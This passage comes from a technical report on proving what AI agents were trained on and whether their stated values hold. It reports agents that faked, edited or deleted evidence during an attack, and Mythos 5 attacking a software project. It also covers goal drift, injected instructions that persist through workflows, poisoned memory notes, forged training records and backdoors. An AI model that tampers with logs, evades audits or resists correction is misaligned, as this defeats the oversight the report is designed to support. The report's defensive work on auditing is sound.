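The draft also lets a reader treat a log as witnessed if it has just one countersignature. A dishonest registry could show one version to witness A and another to witness B, and readers who relied on different witnesses would not notice until they compared checkpoints. Requiring several countersignatures from an agreed list of witnesses would be safer. By the same arithmetic as for Aegis's validators, a reader should require four countersignatures if one of five witnesses may be dishonest.

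Many of the draft's rules came from mistakes that reviewers found in the project's own software. A witness can't check the history of a log it hasn't seen before, so a registry could get a rewritten log countersigned by renaming it. Another flaw let someone forge proofs by claiming that a log had more than about 4.3 billion entries. Two reviewers separately found cases in which the checking program took the public key from the file it was checking. A forger could then invent an agent's whole history, sign it with a new key and enclose that key. The draft now requires checking programs to label such a file "unanchored", even if all its signatures match.

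*AIVS* (Stone, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, packs a log, a signature, the public key and a checking program into one file, so that the recipient needs no outside service. Stone acknowledges that an agent in control of its own logging can fabricate a valid log and that nobody vouches for the key. But a recipient who runs the enclosed program is also trusting a checker supplied by the suspect, which could print "verified" for any log. The hashes also don't cover an action's inputs and outputs. If the purchasing assistant paid the wrong supplier, its operator could change the supplier's name in the log and every hash would still match.

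The project reports that its registry serves more than 600 agents, which is a useful trial. But the project's own test for a first version requires two independent programmers to rebuild the checking program from the text alone and get the same results. No independent programmer had done this by August.

### Events that never reach the log

Under the draft, the registry should guard against omission by returning a signed receipt when it accepts an entry. If the entry never appears under a later checkpoint, whoever holds the receipt can publish it as evidence. This works well against a registry that loses or suppresses entries, but if the registry refuses to issue a receipt, the submitter has no evidence beyond its own claim that it submitted the entry.

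Receipts are much less useful against the operator, who normally submits the entries. If the operator gives the purchasing assistant a secret instruction and doesn't register it, no receipt exists and every proof still succeeds. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) calls for an independent party to hold the evidence because operators can alter their own logs. Independent custody prevents later changes, but the custodian still receives only the entries that somebody submits.

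Putting the recorder between the agent and its tools can reduce omissions. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a system in which an agent's tool calls go through a separate service that decides whether to allow them and logs them. The agent can't write to this log, and when it tells another agent that a test passed, it has to attach the log entry. In a benchmark of messages between agents, the system accepted 10 of 712 false claims. All ten cited a real event that a later one had invalidated, such as a test that passed before someone changed the code. An old approval of a system prompt could mislead a customer in the same way.

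Ghosh assumes that whoever runs the recording service is honest, and says that the method can't prove an event didn't happen, since the sender chooses which entries to show. An auditor who suspects the operator therefore needs records from somebody else. For payments, the bank and the supplier keep their own records, and a payment that appears in the bank's records but not in the agent's log is good evidence of an omission. But outside parties usually have no record of a changed system prompt, so omissions are hardest to find in the entries that matter most for an agent's values. For those entries, the auditor has to rely instead on attestation or proofs of what the machine was running.

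### A parent that never agreed

Agents increasingly hire other agents, and a record of who delegated work to whom can be false even if nobody has altered it. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, August 2026) examines records in which the hired agent, or child, cites the hash of the hiring agent's, or parent's, record, and the child's operator signs the result. Because the parent's record may be public, anyone with the child's key can cite any parent. A thief who stole a small delivery company's key could make it appear that a bank's agent had hired the company's agent.

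Neither a linked list nor a Merkle tree prevents a log's keeper from adding a false record. Witnesses wouldn't flag it either, because the false record is a new entry and changes no earlier ones. Liu and Yu propose that the parent's operator also sign each link.

| Stolen key | What the thief tries | Only the child's operator signs | Both operators sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's | Cite a parent that never agreed | Accepted | Rejected |
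| Parent's | Change the parent's record after a child has cited it | Rejected | Rejected |
| One operator's | Rewrite a series of that operator's own latest records | Accepted | Accepted |
| Both | Invent a link between them | Accepted | Accepted |

The extra signature takes little time. In a test with a small workflow on one computer, the average task took 813 milliseconds with it and 771 without any records. The bigger drawback is that the parent agent's operator has to be online when the agent delegates work, or the delegation fails. That seems worthwhile when the two operators are different companies. Within one company, the second signature adds nothing, because the same operator would make both.

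### What a blockchain adds

An operator can also publish its log's hashes on a blockchain, where it can't remove them later. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes this partly in response to the 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by agents from OpenAI's internal security tests. Investigators documented attempts to fake, edit or delete evidence in the transcripts. Hashes stored outside the agents' reach would have exposed changes to anything recorded before the tampering.

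Brömme cautions that a hash on a blockchain, like any timestamp, shows only that the record existed by a certain date. The record may be false, and others may be missing. A compromised logging program could suppress a real message and anchor a harmless substitute. Fees and delays may also put entries on the blockchain out of order, so the records need their own sequence numbers and links.

A dishonest operator could anchor two versions of entry two on the same afternoon, one recording that a calendar was added and the other that a payment tool was added. Months later, the operator could reveal whichever version suited it, with a genuine date. To prevent this, the agent needs a single public sequence in which every update refers to the one before, as in Suzuki's experiment, and its customers have to know which sequence that is.

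In a 2026 Internet-Draft, Reilly goes much further, claiming to make alignment "a cryptographically provable fact" and citing a Bitcoin block from 18 March 2026 as evidence of the framework's priority. The Bitcoin entry can show that a document describing the framework existed by that date, but it is not evidence that any AI system is aligned.

Blockchains have an advantage over a few witnesses because everyone can see the same sequence, which makes it hard to show different versions to different readers. For most agents, that advantage probably isn't worth the extra cost and delay. Brömme accepts that trusted timestamps or transparency logs could serve instead, provided somebody outside the operator's control runs them.

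### Records that outlive their keys

An investigator may need an agent's creation record ten years after someone signed it, and by then a thief may have the key. Until the owner notices the theft and revokes the key, nobody can tell the thief's signatures from the owner's. The 1F916 Protocol Project says this period can be shortened but not eliminated. Its remedy is to log the revocation, so everyone can see which entries came before it.

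A log needs a rule for entries made between the theft of a signing key and its revocation. Accepting them all would let in the thief's forgeries, but if operators can disown entries by naming an earlier date of theft, a dishonest one can invent a theft to escape an embarrassing entry. In 2020, DigiCert went back to the last state it knew to be good, which is reasonable for certificates because their owners can get new ones. An agent's history can't be reissued, so the operator should have to produce evidence of the theft from someone else.

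A break in the signature scheme would be worse than the theft of a key because it would expose every key at once. The agent record draft, AIVS and the systems built by Ghosh and by Liu and Yu all use Ed25519, which belongs to the elliptic-curve family covered by the warnings of December 2026. A large quantum computer could work out an Ed25519 private key from the public one. An attacker could then forge checkpoints and countersignatures for a history that never happened. Only people who had kept genuine old checkpoints could prove the fraud.

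Hash functions should hold up better against quantum computers. The best known quantum search would reduce the work of finding an input for a given SHA-256 hash from about 2^256 steps to about 2^128, which is still infeasible. As a precaution, Brömme suggests the longer SHA-512 for records that must last. Some signature schemes rely only on hash functions, and the US government standardized one, SLH-DSA, in 2024. These schemes suit logs well because logs already depend on a secure hash function.

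Some hash-based signature schemes can sign only a limited number of messages with each key. If a log signs a checkpoint every five minutes, a key good for 2^20 signatures would last almost ten years. But the signing machine must never use the same part of the key twice, and restoring the machine from a backup could cause it to do so. SLH-DSA avoids this problem, but its signatures are longer.

The registry can protect old entries without re-signing each one. While the old signature scheme is still sound, it can have an outside authority timestamp the latest checkpoint, its countersignatures and the public keys together, using a post-quantum signature. Because the Merkle root commits to every earlier entry, this one timestamp protects the whole log for as long as the hash function remains secure. The witnesses should also renew their own copies, because once the old scheme is broken, a dishonest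 operator could put a new timestamp on a false history, and those copies would be the evidence against it.

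## Whether trained weights can be tied to the written values

Even if a creation record can still be verified after its keys expire, it shows only that somebody listed the values statement and the weights together, not that the developer used the statement to make the weights. To establish that link, the developer would have to show that it trained the model on the statement and did no undeclared training. Because a language model first learns from trillions of words of ordinary text, the developer has to claim that its whole list of training material is complete, which is usually harder to support than the claim that one particular document is on the list.

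### Repeating parts of the training

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the trainer runs the model on a batch of examples, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Anyone who has the weights from before a step, the batch and the settings can repeat the step and compare the result with the weights the trainer recorded.

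Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this into a procedure. They wanted owners of stolen models to be able to prove who had trained them, and customers to be able to check training that they had paid someone else to do. It works as follows:

1. Every k steps, the trainer saves a snapshot of the weights. The trainer also records the settings, the examples used at each step and a hash of those examples.
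2. The trainer signs and timestamps this record.
3. The verifier runs a statistical test to see whether the starting weights look random. If the trainer started from an existing model, the verifier asks for a separate proof of how that model came about.
4. For each pass through the data, the verifier finds the neighbouring snapshots that differ most and repeats the k steps between them.
5. The verifier accepts the result if d(W′, W) ≤ δ, where W′ is the repeated snapshot, W is the recorded one, d measures the distance between them and δ is a tolerance.

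The tolerance is necessary because chips round numbers differently, so even an honest repeat of the training gives slightly different weights. Checking only the largest changes saves computation. Honest training changes the weights gradually, whereas Jia and colleagues expected a forger to need a large change somewhere.

The proof for the starting weights matters a great deal because developers usually train a model on the written values after it has learned language. Without that proof, the record would show only that a model of unknown history received some extra training.

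### Forged training records

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) showed how a forger who has an image classifier's final weights can invent a training history that leads to them. The forger chooses starting weights that would pass as random but are as close as possible to the final ones, then spaces invented snapshots evenly between the two, so that neighbouring snapshots differ by less than the verifier's tolerance. Finally, the forger alters the training images, too slightly for a person to notice, until training on them hardly moves the weights. A verifier who repeats the training steps from one snapshot then ends up almost where they started, which is close enough to the next snapshot for the forgery to pass.

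On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, honest training took 78,000 steps. Forged records with between 1,000 and 4,000 steps passed the checks and took less time to produce. The forgery also worked when the forger and the original trainer had no images in common.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack relied on lenient settings. In one experiment, the forgers had let the model differ by 10% after every 100 steps, but the verifier is supposed to choose both numbers. When Fang and colleagues made them ten times smaller, the attack stopped working. They then built attacks that work across different settings and need a fraction of the computation. One weakness they identified is that the verifier checks the largest changes, which lets a forger control which steps it repeats.

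They concluded that a provably secure version requires a better theory of how deep learning works. A verifier can't set the tolerance correctly without knowing how rounding errors grow during training. Nor has anyone proved that producing a convincing history from the final weights takes as much work as the original training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed resistance to such attacks as unsolved.

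A dishonest developer is even harder to defend against than these forgers. Jia and colleagues counted a forgery as successful only if it took fewer resources than honest training, because they were concerned with thieves. A developer that wants to hide what it trained on has already paid for the training and might be willing to spend more on a false record.

### Fixing the data before training starts

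Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, took on this opponent. In their method, proof-of-training-data, the trainer gives the verifier the training data, the code and the snapshots, and the verifier tests whether that data really produced those weights. To make a false history hard to construct, the data determines the random choices made in training. The trainer computes a seed

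s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

where d₁ to dₙ are the training examples, H is a hash function, ∘ joins strings together and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks. A public procedure turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the examples.

Changing one letter of one example changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the order of the examples. Neither is known until the examples are final, so a forger can't design examples to push the weights in a chosen direction. Goldwasser and colleagues described how a trainer could plant a backdoor by choosing special "random" numbers. Under this rule, such a trainer could pick only among the roughly 4.3 billion seeds that r allows.

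If the training data includes the values statement, its exact wording helps determine the seed. If the developer later substituted a kinder version, the order of the data would no longer match the snapshots. But this shows only that the text was in the declared data, because the developer could include it when computing the seed and skip it in training.

To find out whether a model trained on its declared data, Choi and colleagues use the fact that models briefly remember recent examples too well. They measure this as

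M(d, W) = (average loss of W on unseen examples) − (loss of W on d)

where the loss is a measure of how badly the model with weights W predicts a piece of text. For an example d, M should jump in the first snapshot after the model trained on d and then slowly fade. The verifier can look for this jump by running the model, which is much cheaper than repeating the training.

They tested the idea on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens. The jump appeared where expected, both in GPT-2 and in published snapshots of the Pythia models, which have up to 1 billion parameters. It was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training. Checking 1% of the data would add about 1.3% to the cost of training. The table shows the test results for four kinds of forgery.

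| What the forger does | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Joins the records of two different training runs | The weights jump at the join, and later snapshots have no memory of the earlier data |
| Hides the join with invented snapshots | The invented snapshots show no fresh memory of the data they supposedly came from |
| Skips part of the declared data | Too many examples in that stretch show no jump in memory |
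| Adds undeclared data | The memory test finds nothing, but the weights change more than expected, and repeating the stretch gives a different result |

The method is better at showing that the model trained on the declared data than at showing that there was no other data, because the verifier can't test the model's memory of documents the verifier has never seen. Choi and colleagues could detect additions of 5% to 50% within a stretch of training, but they say the method would miss modest additions in a few places, as well as an inserted backdoor. It would also be hard to show that the developer had used the values statement, because the tests detected missing data when the developer skipped at least 5% of a stretch, and a values statement is a single document among millions.

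The method also doesn't fit reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies during training and learns from their scores, because the trainer can't hash replies that don't exist yet. Choi and colleagues can handle datasets that arrive in sequence by computing a new seed for each, as long as each is large, but in reinforcement learning the replies depend on the model's current weights. This gap is serious because developers often use reinforcement learning to train their values into a model.

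### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Cryptographic proofs avoid the tolerances that forgers exploit and let the developer keep its data private. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The developer commits to a dataset D and a model M, and proves that M = Train(D) for a public training procedure. An honest developer can always produce a valid proof. Producing one requires a dataset that yields M under that procedure, and the proof reveals nothing else about D or M.

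Most early work covered models such as decision trees, which are far simpler than language models, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). The same paper reports that the zkDL system could prove a training step for a 10-million-parameter network in under a second. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that another system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image classifier. They say that proofs of full training require too much computation to be practical for large language models.

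The main advance since 2025 has been to reduce how much training must be proved by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves each LoRA step in 17 to 31 seconds and combines the results into a final proof that a laptop can check in under 0.2 seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists VeriLoRA, which takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, so a week of LoRA training would take about 19 years to prove on the same hardware, or a week on 1,000 times as much hardware.

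An auditor could instead ask for proofs of a random sample of training steps. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model for 10,000 steps and commits to the weights after each one, and the auditor then picks 300 steps. Proving those steps at VeriLoRA's speed would take 10 to 21 hours, which seems practical for a model of this size. The auditor would have about a 95% chance of catching a developer who falsified 1% of the steps, but only a 14% chance if the developer falsified five.

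A proof for every step would rule out undeclared training between the starting and final weights, because each step must begin from the weights the previous step produced. It would not show how the starting weights were made. If the frozen model already had a secret loyalty, a developer could fine-tune it on an excellent values statement and prove every step without revealing that loyalty.

### Signed pipelines and hardware receipts

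Hardware can provide evidence of how a model was trained with much less computation, if the auditor trusts the hardware. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel Labs that produces a signed record each time a developer cleans a dataset, trains a model or evaluates one. Each step runs in a trusted execution environment, which signs the hashes of the step's inputs and outputs. Each record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so an auditor can trace a finished model back to the raw data. A public log with a Merkle tree stores the records.

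Atlas added less than 8% to the training time in tests that fine-tuned two small language models. The prototype's attestation covers the main processor, but large models are trained almost entirely on graphics chips. Spoczynski and colleagues expect newer chips to close this gap. They also assume that whoever runs the log is honest, so Atlas would need outside witnesses if the developer ran it.

For the purchasing assistant, an Atlas record could list the hash of the values statement among the inputs to fine-tuning. This is much better than listing the text and the weights side by side in a manifest. But a program can open a file without using it, so an auditor would also have to read the attested training code to see what the code did with the text.

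Until graphics chips with their own protection are common, a trusted processor can check the work of untrusted graphics chips. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* for differentially private training, which adds noise so that a model reveals little about any one person's data. The trusted processor keeps the weights, adds the noise and recomputes a random sample of the graphics chips' results. Training this way took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary private training, whereas running everything on the trusted processor took at least eight times as long.

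In these tests, a dishonest trainer gained little by cheating in fewer than 50 steps, which was under 1% of the run. That is reassuring for privacy but doesn't carry over to values, because the trainer wanted a more accurate model, which takes sustained cheating, and private training strictly limits how far any one example can move the weights. Ordinary training might not have that limit, and someone who wants to plant a backdoor may need only a few steps. Ge and colleagues also point out that any tolerance for rounding lets a dishonest trainer hide some small changes, so their system keeps a running total of the differences it has tolerated.

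The most ambitious proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that monitors everything going in and out. Breaking the enclosure would erase the key that signs the processor's reports. During training, the guarantee processors would issue receipts stating which data each chip processed and how, including hashes of the data. Other guarantee processors would combine these into a receipt that traces the finished model back to its random starting weights.

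Because such receipts would cover every step, extra training would either appear in them or break the chain. Petrie and colleagues mention that someone could still get around this by disguising computation as training data. This loophole is important for values because a developer could train a second model elsewhere to favour certain suppliers, have it write thousands of harmless-looking conversations, and declare those as ordinary data. The receipts would list the conversations accurately without showing how they were made, so the data would need receipts of its own.

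Petrie and colleagues expected the necessary physical security and software to take several years to develop. They write that it may be possible to verify that a developer trained a model in a particular way to follow a specific constitution or model spec, but that how to do this is an open problem.

### From the text to the final hash

Such a proof would depend on how the developer uses the text. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model compares pairs of replies and chooses the one that better follows a written principle. The developer trains a reward model on these choices to score replies, then uses reinforcement learning to train the agent's model to write replies that score well. A complete record for the purchasing assistant would need the following parts.

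| Part | What the record has to contain | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The hash of the values statement, with a timestamp from before training | Whether anyone used it |
| Generated data | The judging model's hash, its full prompts, and all its choices, including any that the developer threw away | Whether the text affected the choices |
| Reward model | Its starting weights, its training steps and its final hash | How well it scores replies unlike those it trained on |
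| Training steps | The agent's starting weights and their history, and each reply, score and change to the weights | What the model learned from them |
| Final hash | Evidence that the last weights are the ones in the manifest | How the agent will behave with its prompt and tools |

The main obstacle to most of this is the amount of computation required. The developer could prove the judging model's choices with a system like Solberg's Sable, or let an auditor repeat a sample of them. Reinforcement learning takes more computation to prove, because each step includes generating and scoring replies as well as updating the weights. None of the proof systems above covers all of that, but hardware receipts could in principle. The last part only requires comparing hashes, unless someone has compressed the model, in which case the conversion needs its own record.

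The weakest link between the written values and the trained weights is the step from the text to the generated data, and more computing power won't fix it. Reward-model training and reinforcement learning follow fixed rules, so an auditor can check whether the developer applied them correctly. No such rule determines which choices a values statement requires. A proof can show that the statement was in the judging model's prompt when the model made a choice, but not that the statement affected the choice. If people write the examples instead, this step has no computation to prove.

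An auditor could estimate the statement's influence by removing it from the judging model's prompt. Suppose the model compares 1,000 pairs of replies with the statement and the same 1,000 without it. If it makes the same choice in 990 of them, the statement had very little effect, and the agent's values came mostly from the judging model's existing preferences. A stricter test would compare the results with those for a different values statement. Either test would take little compute and would probably be more informative than a proof that the statement was in the prompt.

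Another problem is that a developer might generate 100,000 genuine choices and keep only the 20,000 that suit its commercial interests. The developer also decides which situations to ask about, and an assistant trained on no examples of bribery may not apply a rule against it. To limit this, the record has to include the discarded choices, and the developer has to set its selection rule before it sees the results.

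Searching a finished model for traces of a values statement would not show whether the model was trained to follow it. Liang and colleagues can prove how well a model with secret weights predicts a given passage, and unusually good predictions suggest that the model saw the passage in training. But a well-known values statement is copied across the web, so many models may have memorized it. And in constitutional AI, only the judging model needs to read the statement, so a model could be trained faithfully on it and show no memory of its wording.

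### Proven training and actual conduct

Even if the whole record were sound, it would prove only what the developer did to the model. A zero-knowledge proof would have been valid even for the models in Kaneko's hard version, which memorized their examples without learning the rule behind them. Similarly, a model can learn to refuse every bribe in its training data without learning to refuse bribes in general.

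Different kinds of training can also conflict. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that training rewarded Mythos 5 too strongly for finishing tasks. If they were right, a record of only the training on values would have omitted this. A record of all the training would have included it, but someone would still have had to notice the conflict among a huge number of steps.

In zkLLMPoT, a scheme by Liang and colleagues, the developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves the model's score without revealing the weights. The score could measure how readily the model refuses harmful requests, for example. Despite the scheme's name, it does not prove how the developer trained the model. For the parts of the calculation that Liang and colleagues measured, a proof over 512 tokens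 took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion.

Proof of a test score is closer to what a customer wants to know, and producing it takes no more computation when training is longer. But a score on short passages is weak evidence about an agent that works for hours. An auditor limited to one kind of proof should probably choose the test score when checking for ordinary faults. The training record is more useful for checking whether someone planted a secret loyalty, since Lamerton and Roger found that screening the data worked better than questioning the models.

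## Whether an agent's values should stay fixed, and what changes without any file changing

A training record can at best tie a model to one version of a values statement, and developers keep rewriting these statements. OpenAI revised its Model Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026. If a developer had permanently sealed the first of those texts into an agent, the seal would have prevented corrections to the agent's values as well as secret changes.

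### The case for fixing values at creation

People who rely on an agent usually judge it once. A supplier might ship goods before payment because the purchasing assistant's values statement forbids it to dispute honest invoices. If the operator can delete that rule next month, the supplier has much less protection than it thought. A fixed text would solve this problem and prevent silent capture, in which someone gains control of an agent and turns it to their own ends without telling the people who depend on it. The employee who edited Grok's prompt is a minor example. A new owner of the company would be harder to stop, because they would have the authority to sign the new text.

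Developers accept part of this argument. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, said in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026 that Anthropic was partly trying to "bind our hands", though he was speaking for himself, not the company. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help even Anthropic abuse the power that AI gives it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. But a company can release itself from these promises by rewriting its own text, so they offer little protection unless outsiders can see the changes.

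### The case against

Sealing a text also preserves its mistakes and omissions. In September 2025, after releasing ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI added rules that an agent should stay within an agreed scope and avoid irreversible actions where it can. In December it added principles for users under 18. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record both changes, along with the removal in August 2026 of outdated guidance for older models. A purchasing assistant sealed in early 2025 would still be spending money under rules written mainly for a chatbot. Changes in the law can also make sealed rules outdated. If a government imposed sanctions on one of the assistant's approved suppliers, a fixed list of suppliers would require the assistant to break the law.

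An agent that holds firmly to its original values might also resist correction, which would be dangerous if training had instilled the wrong ones. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to refuse work it objects to, but not to undermine a legitimate decision to retrain it or shut it down. Carlsmith describes this as a final backstop. He adds that even permission to refuse is risky, because if AI systems did most of the world's work, they could shut down institutions by declining to help.

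The case against sealing seems stronger for most of a values statement. A few prohibitions, such as Claude's rule against helping to build biological weapons, are so unlikely to need repeal that a developer could reasonably seal them, but it is hard to decide which rules qualify. In October 2026, OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects, introduced only 13 months earlier, from the "root" level, which neither users nor developers can override, to a level that users can override.

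### A signed chain of versions

A developer can allow changes and still make them visible by publishing each version of the values statement as an entry in a hash-linked log:

v_n = H(v_{n−1}, text_n, models_n, date_n)

Here text_n is the hash of the new text, models_n lists the hashes of the weights it applies to, and date_n is the date it takes effect. The supplier can keep v_n and later check whether the rule about invoices is still in force.

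At OpenAI, anyone in the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and people from several departments approve the final text. If each department had to sign with its own key, no single executive could issue a new version alone, but all the signers would still work for the same company. Aegis gives the vote to software validators, which have their own problems. A more modest safeguard would be an outside signer who confirms only that the developer published the change, say, 30 days before it took effect. The supplier would then have time to stop shipping on credit, and the outsider would have no veto over the agent's values.

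A hash can't restore a lost text, so somebody has to keep every version in full. Corrections should be added as new entries. The 1F916 Protocol Project's draft on agent records requires this for disputes and retractions, where a retraction refers to the earlier claim but must not modify it. For a values statement, keeping the old weights would also help, because investigators could then test how a model trained on the old text behaved. Carlsmith says Anthropic preserves the weights of models that have had significant use.

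**Reaching copies that run a withdrawn version.** A withdrawn values statement still has a valid signature, so a copy of the agent that checks only the signature will keep using it. To prevent this, the developer could issue a short approval each day listing the acceptable versions, and the program that starts the agent could require a recent approval. A copy that restarts daily would then use a withdrawn version for at most about two days. But if the developer's server fails for long enough, every agent stops. If agents are allowed to start without the approval, an attacker can keep a bad version running by blocking the connection.

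A model is much easier to withdraw when one company runs every copy. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. When it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued on newer models. Nobody can do this for open weights on someone else's computer, because the owner can remove any check meant to enforce the withdrawal.

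If a developer loses its only signing key, it can't amend or withdraw the values statement, so the values become fixed by accident. The 1F916 Protocol Project allows recovery only through an arrangement recorded in the log before the loss, such as a spare key kept offline, a group of people who can sign together, or a signed statement naming a successor. Without one, the log's keeper must not attach a new key to the old identity as though nothing had happened. An administrator may restore access, but the log must record this as an administrative decision, not as cryptographic continuity. The rule is strict because a thief could also claim to have lost the key.

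The draft recommends signing a planned change of a witness's key with both the old key and the new one, because a single signature shows only that one party wanted the change. The same rule would suit a company taking over another company's agents.

### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's histories record

OpenAI has the more useful public history. OpenAI says its GitHub page contains the source text of the Model Spec and an archive of every released version starting with the second, dated 12 February 2025. Versions also have dated pages, so a reader can open the text of 27 October 2025 and compare it with the one that OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced on 29 October 2026.

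Zvi Mowshowitz did much the same when the October 2026 version came out. For *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he worked from a document that marked every difference from the previous text. OpenAI's changelog openly listed the demotion of the side-effects rule, but Mowshowitz objected that sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious had also been removed, under the description "deleting style guidance". He also found that OpenAI's red-line principles were unchanged. Access to the full texts lets readers dispute the developer's account of a revision in the changelog.

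It is much harder to find out which version applies to a deployed model. OpenAI's release notes for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol don't name a version of the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI also released an update that made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering for some users, but left the main GPT-6 model for paying subscribers unchanged. Releasebot's collection of company announcements, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, lists this update and the new Model Spec as separate entries. The new Model Spec discourages flattery, but the entry for the update doesn't mention it.

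OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. When the October version appeared, OpenAI admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the text, the company may correct the model or revise the text. Revising the text is sometimes sensible, but a customer who sees that the text and the model agree can't tell which of them OpenAI changed.

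OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for how well models follow the Model Spec. Older models score slightly worse, which OpenAI attributes partly to judging them against newer rules. A test result should therefore name the version of the Model Spec as well as the model.

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says that the text directly shapes Claude's behaviour through training, though Claude's outputs may not always live up to it. The company also promises to report differences between its intentions and Claude's behaviour, for example in its models' system cards. *Claude's Constitution* calls the document the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude, but the document applies only to the main models for general use. Carlsmith would ideally want such a text to also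 cover research models and models a company uses internally. A customer therefore needs to know whether the constitution applies to a model and, if so, which version.

Both companies could fix much of this with little effort by publishing, with each model release, the hash of the values statement used in training and the hash of the one used in testing. These would be signed claims, not proofs, but an auditor would know which text to hold the developer to. No accepted standard seems to require this. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance for writing such documents.

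### How conduct shifts while every hash matches

Even if the developer never changes the values statement, the agent may start to behave differently. A model's next action depends on its weights W, its fixed instructions s, its memory m and everything else in its current context c:

action ~ P(· | W, s, m, c)

The symbol ~ means the model draws the action from a probability distribution. A manifest usually covers W and s, while m and c change throughout the day.

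Sometimes W also changes while the operator's files stay the same. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on 24 November 2026 the company updated the model behind the name "chat-latest", which it does regularly. An agent whose settings file contained that name received a different model that day, although the file's hash did not change. OpenAI recommends its GPT-6.2 models for production use instead. Naming the exact version in the settings file would avoid the problem, provided the supplier actually serves that version.

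Agents can drift from their instructions during long tasks. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in the system prompt and then exposed them to competing objectives as they worked. Every model drifted to some degree. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to copy patterns from the context as the context got longer, which suggests that an agent can start to follow the pattern of its earlier actions over its instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so the study is better evidence that drift happens than of how often it happens today.

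A short text can affect an agent's behavior as much as a long history can. In the replays of Mythos 5's attack on a software project, adding a "DO NOT ATTACK" section to the model's summary of its work stopped the attack in most runs. A manifest of the weights and system prompt would have been identical with and without that section.

Memory can have a similar effect over weeks. Suppose the purchasing assistant notes that one supplier delivers quickly, then that the finance team approved its last six orders, and then that asking for approval delayed the seventh. Each note is true, but together they may lead the assistant to stop asking for approval. OpenAI's October 2026 revision adds several pages on using past conversations, and Mowshowitz summarizes part of the advice as adjusting to a user's history without overgeneralizing from it. The 1F916 draft recommends that agents treat recalled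 memories as data to evaluate again and never as instructions. That is good advice, but a language model receives both data and instructions as text and may not distinguish them.

Instructions hidden in retrieved text work faster. Zhou describes a type of attack in which an injected instruction persists through several stages of a workflow and makes later agents refuse legitimate tasks or produce harmful content. An auditor who replayed the affected step might not detect the attack. They would give the declared model the same poisoned input, get the same bad answer, and correctly conclude that nobody had swapped the model.

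New surroundings can change an agent's behavior even without an attacker. OpenAI acknowledges that training can't cover every situation, and that a model may learn to give the right answers in training for unintended reasons. For example, a model may treat real people as part of a test. The October 2026 Model Spec has a root-level rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. Mowshowitz asks why the rule mentions only side effects, when direct effects may be just as real.

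### Deciding what to hash

An operator might respond by adding memory to the configuration hash. If the purchasing assistant saves 40 notes on each of 250 working days, this would produce 10,000 alarms a year, nearly all for ordinary updates. Zhou's certificate avoids this by leaving memory out, so no change to memory can trigger an alarm.

The agent could also record a new hash whenever it saves a note and check the note against it at the start of the next session, as in the 1F916 draft. That stops the false alarms, but an agent tricked into saving a harmful note will record a valid hash for it.

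| What the check covers | Ordinary new note | Intruder edits a stored note | Agent saves a note that a malicious web page suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, prompt and tools only | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| The same, and memory as it was at creation | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
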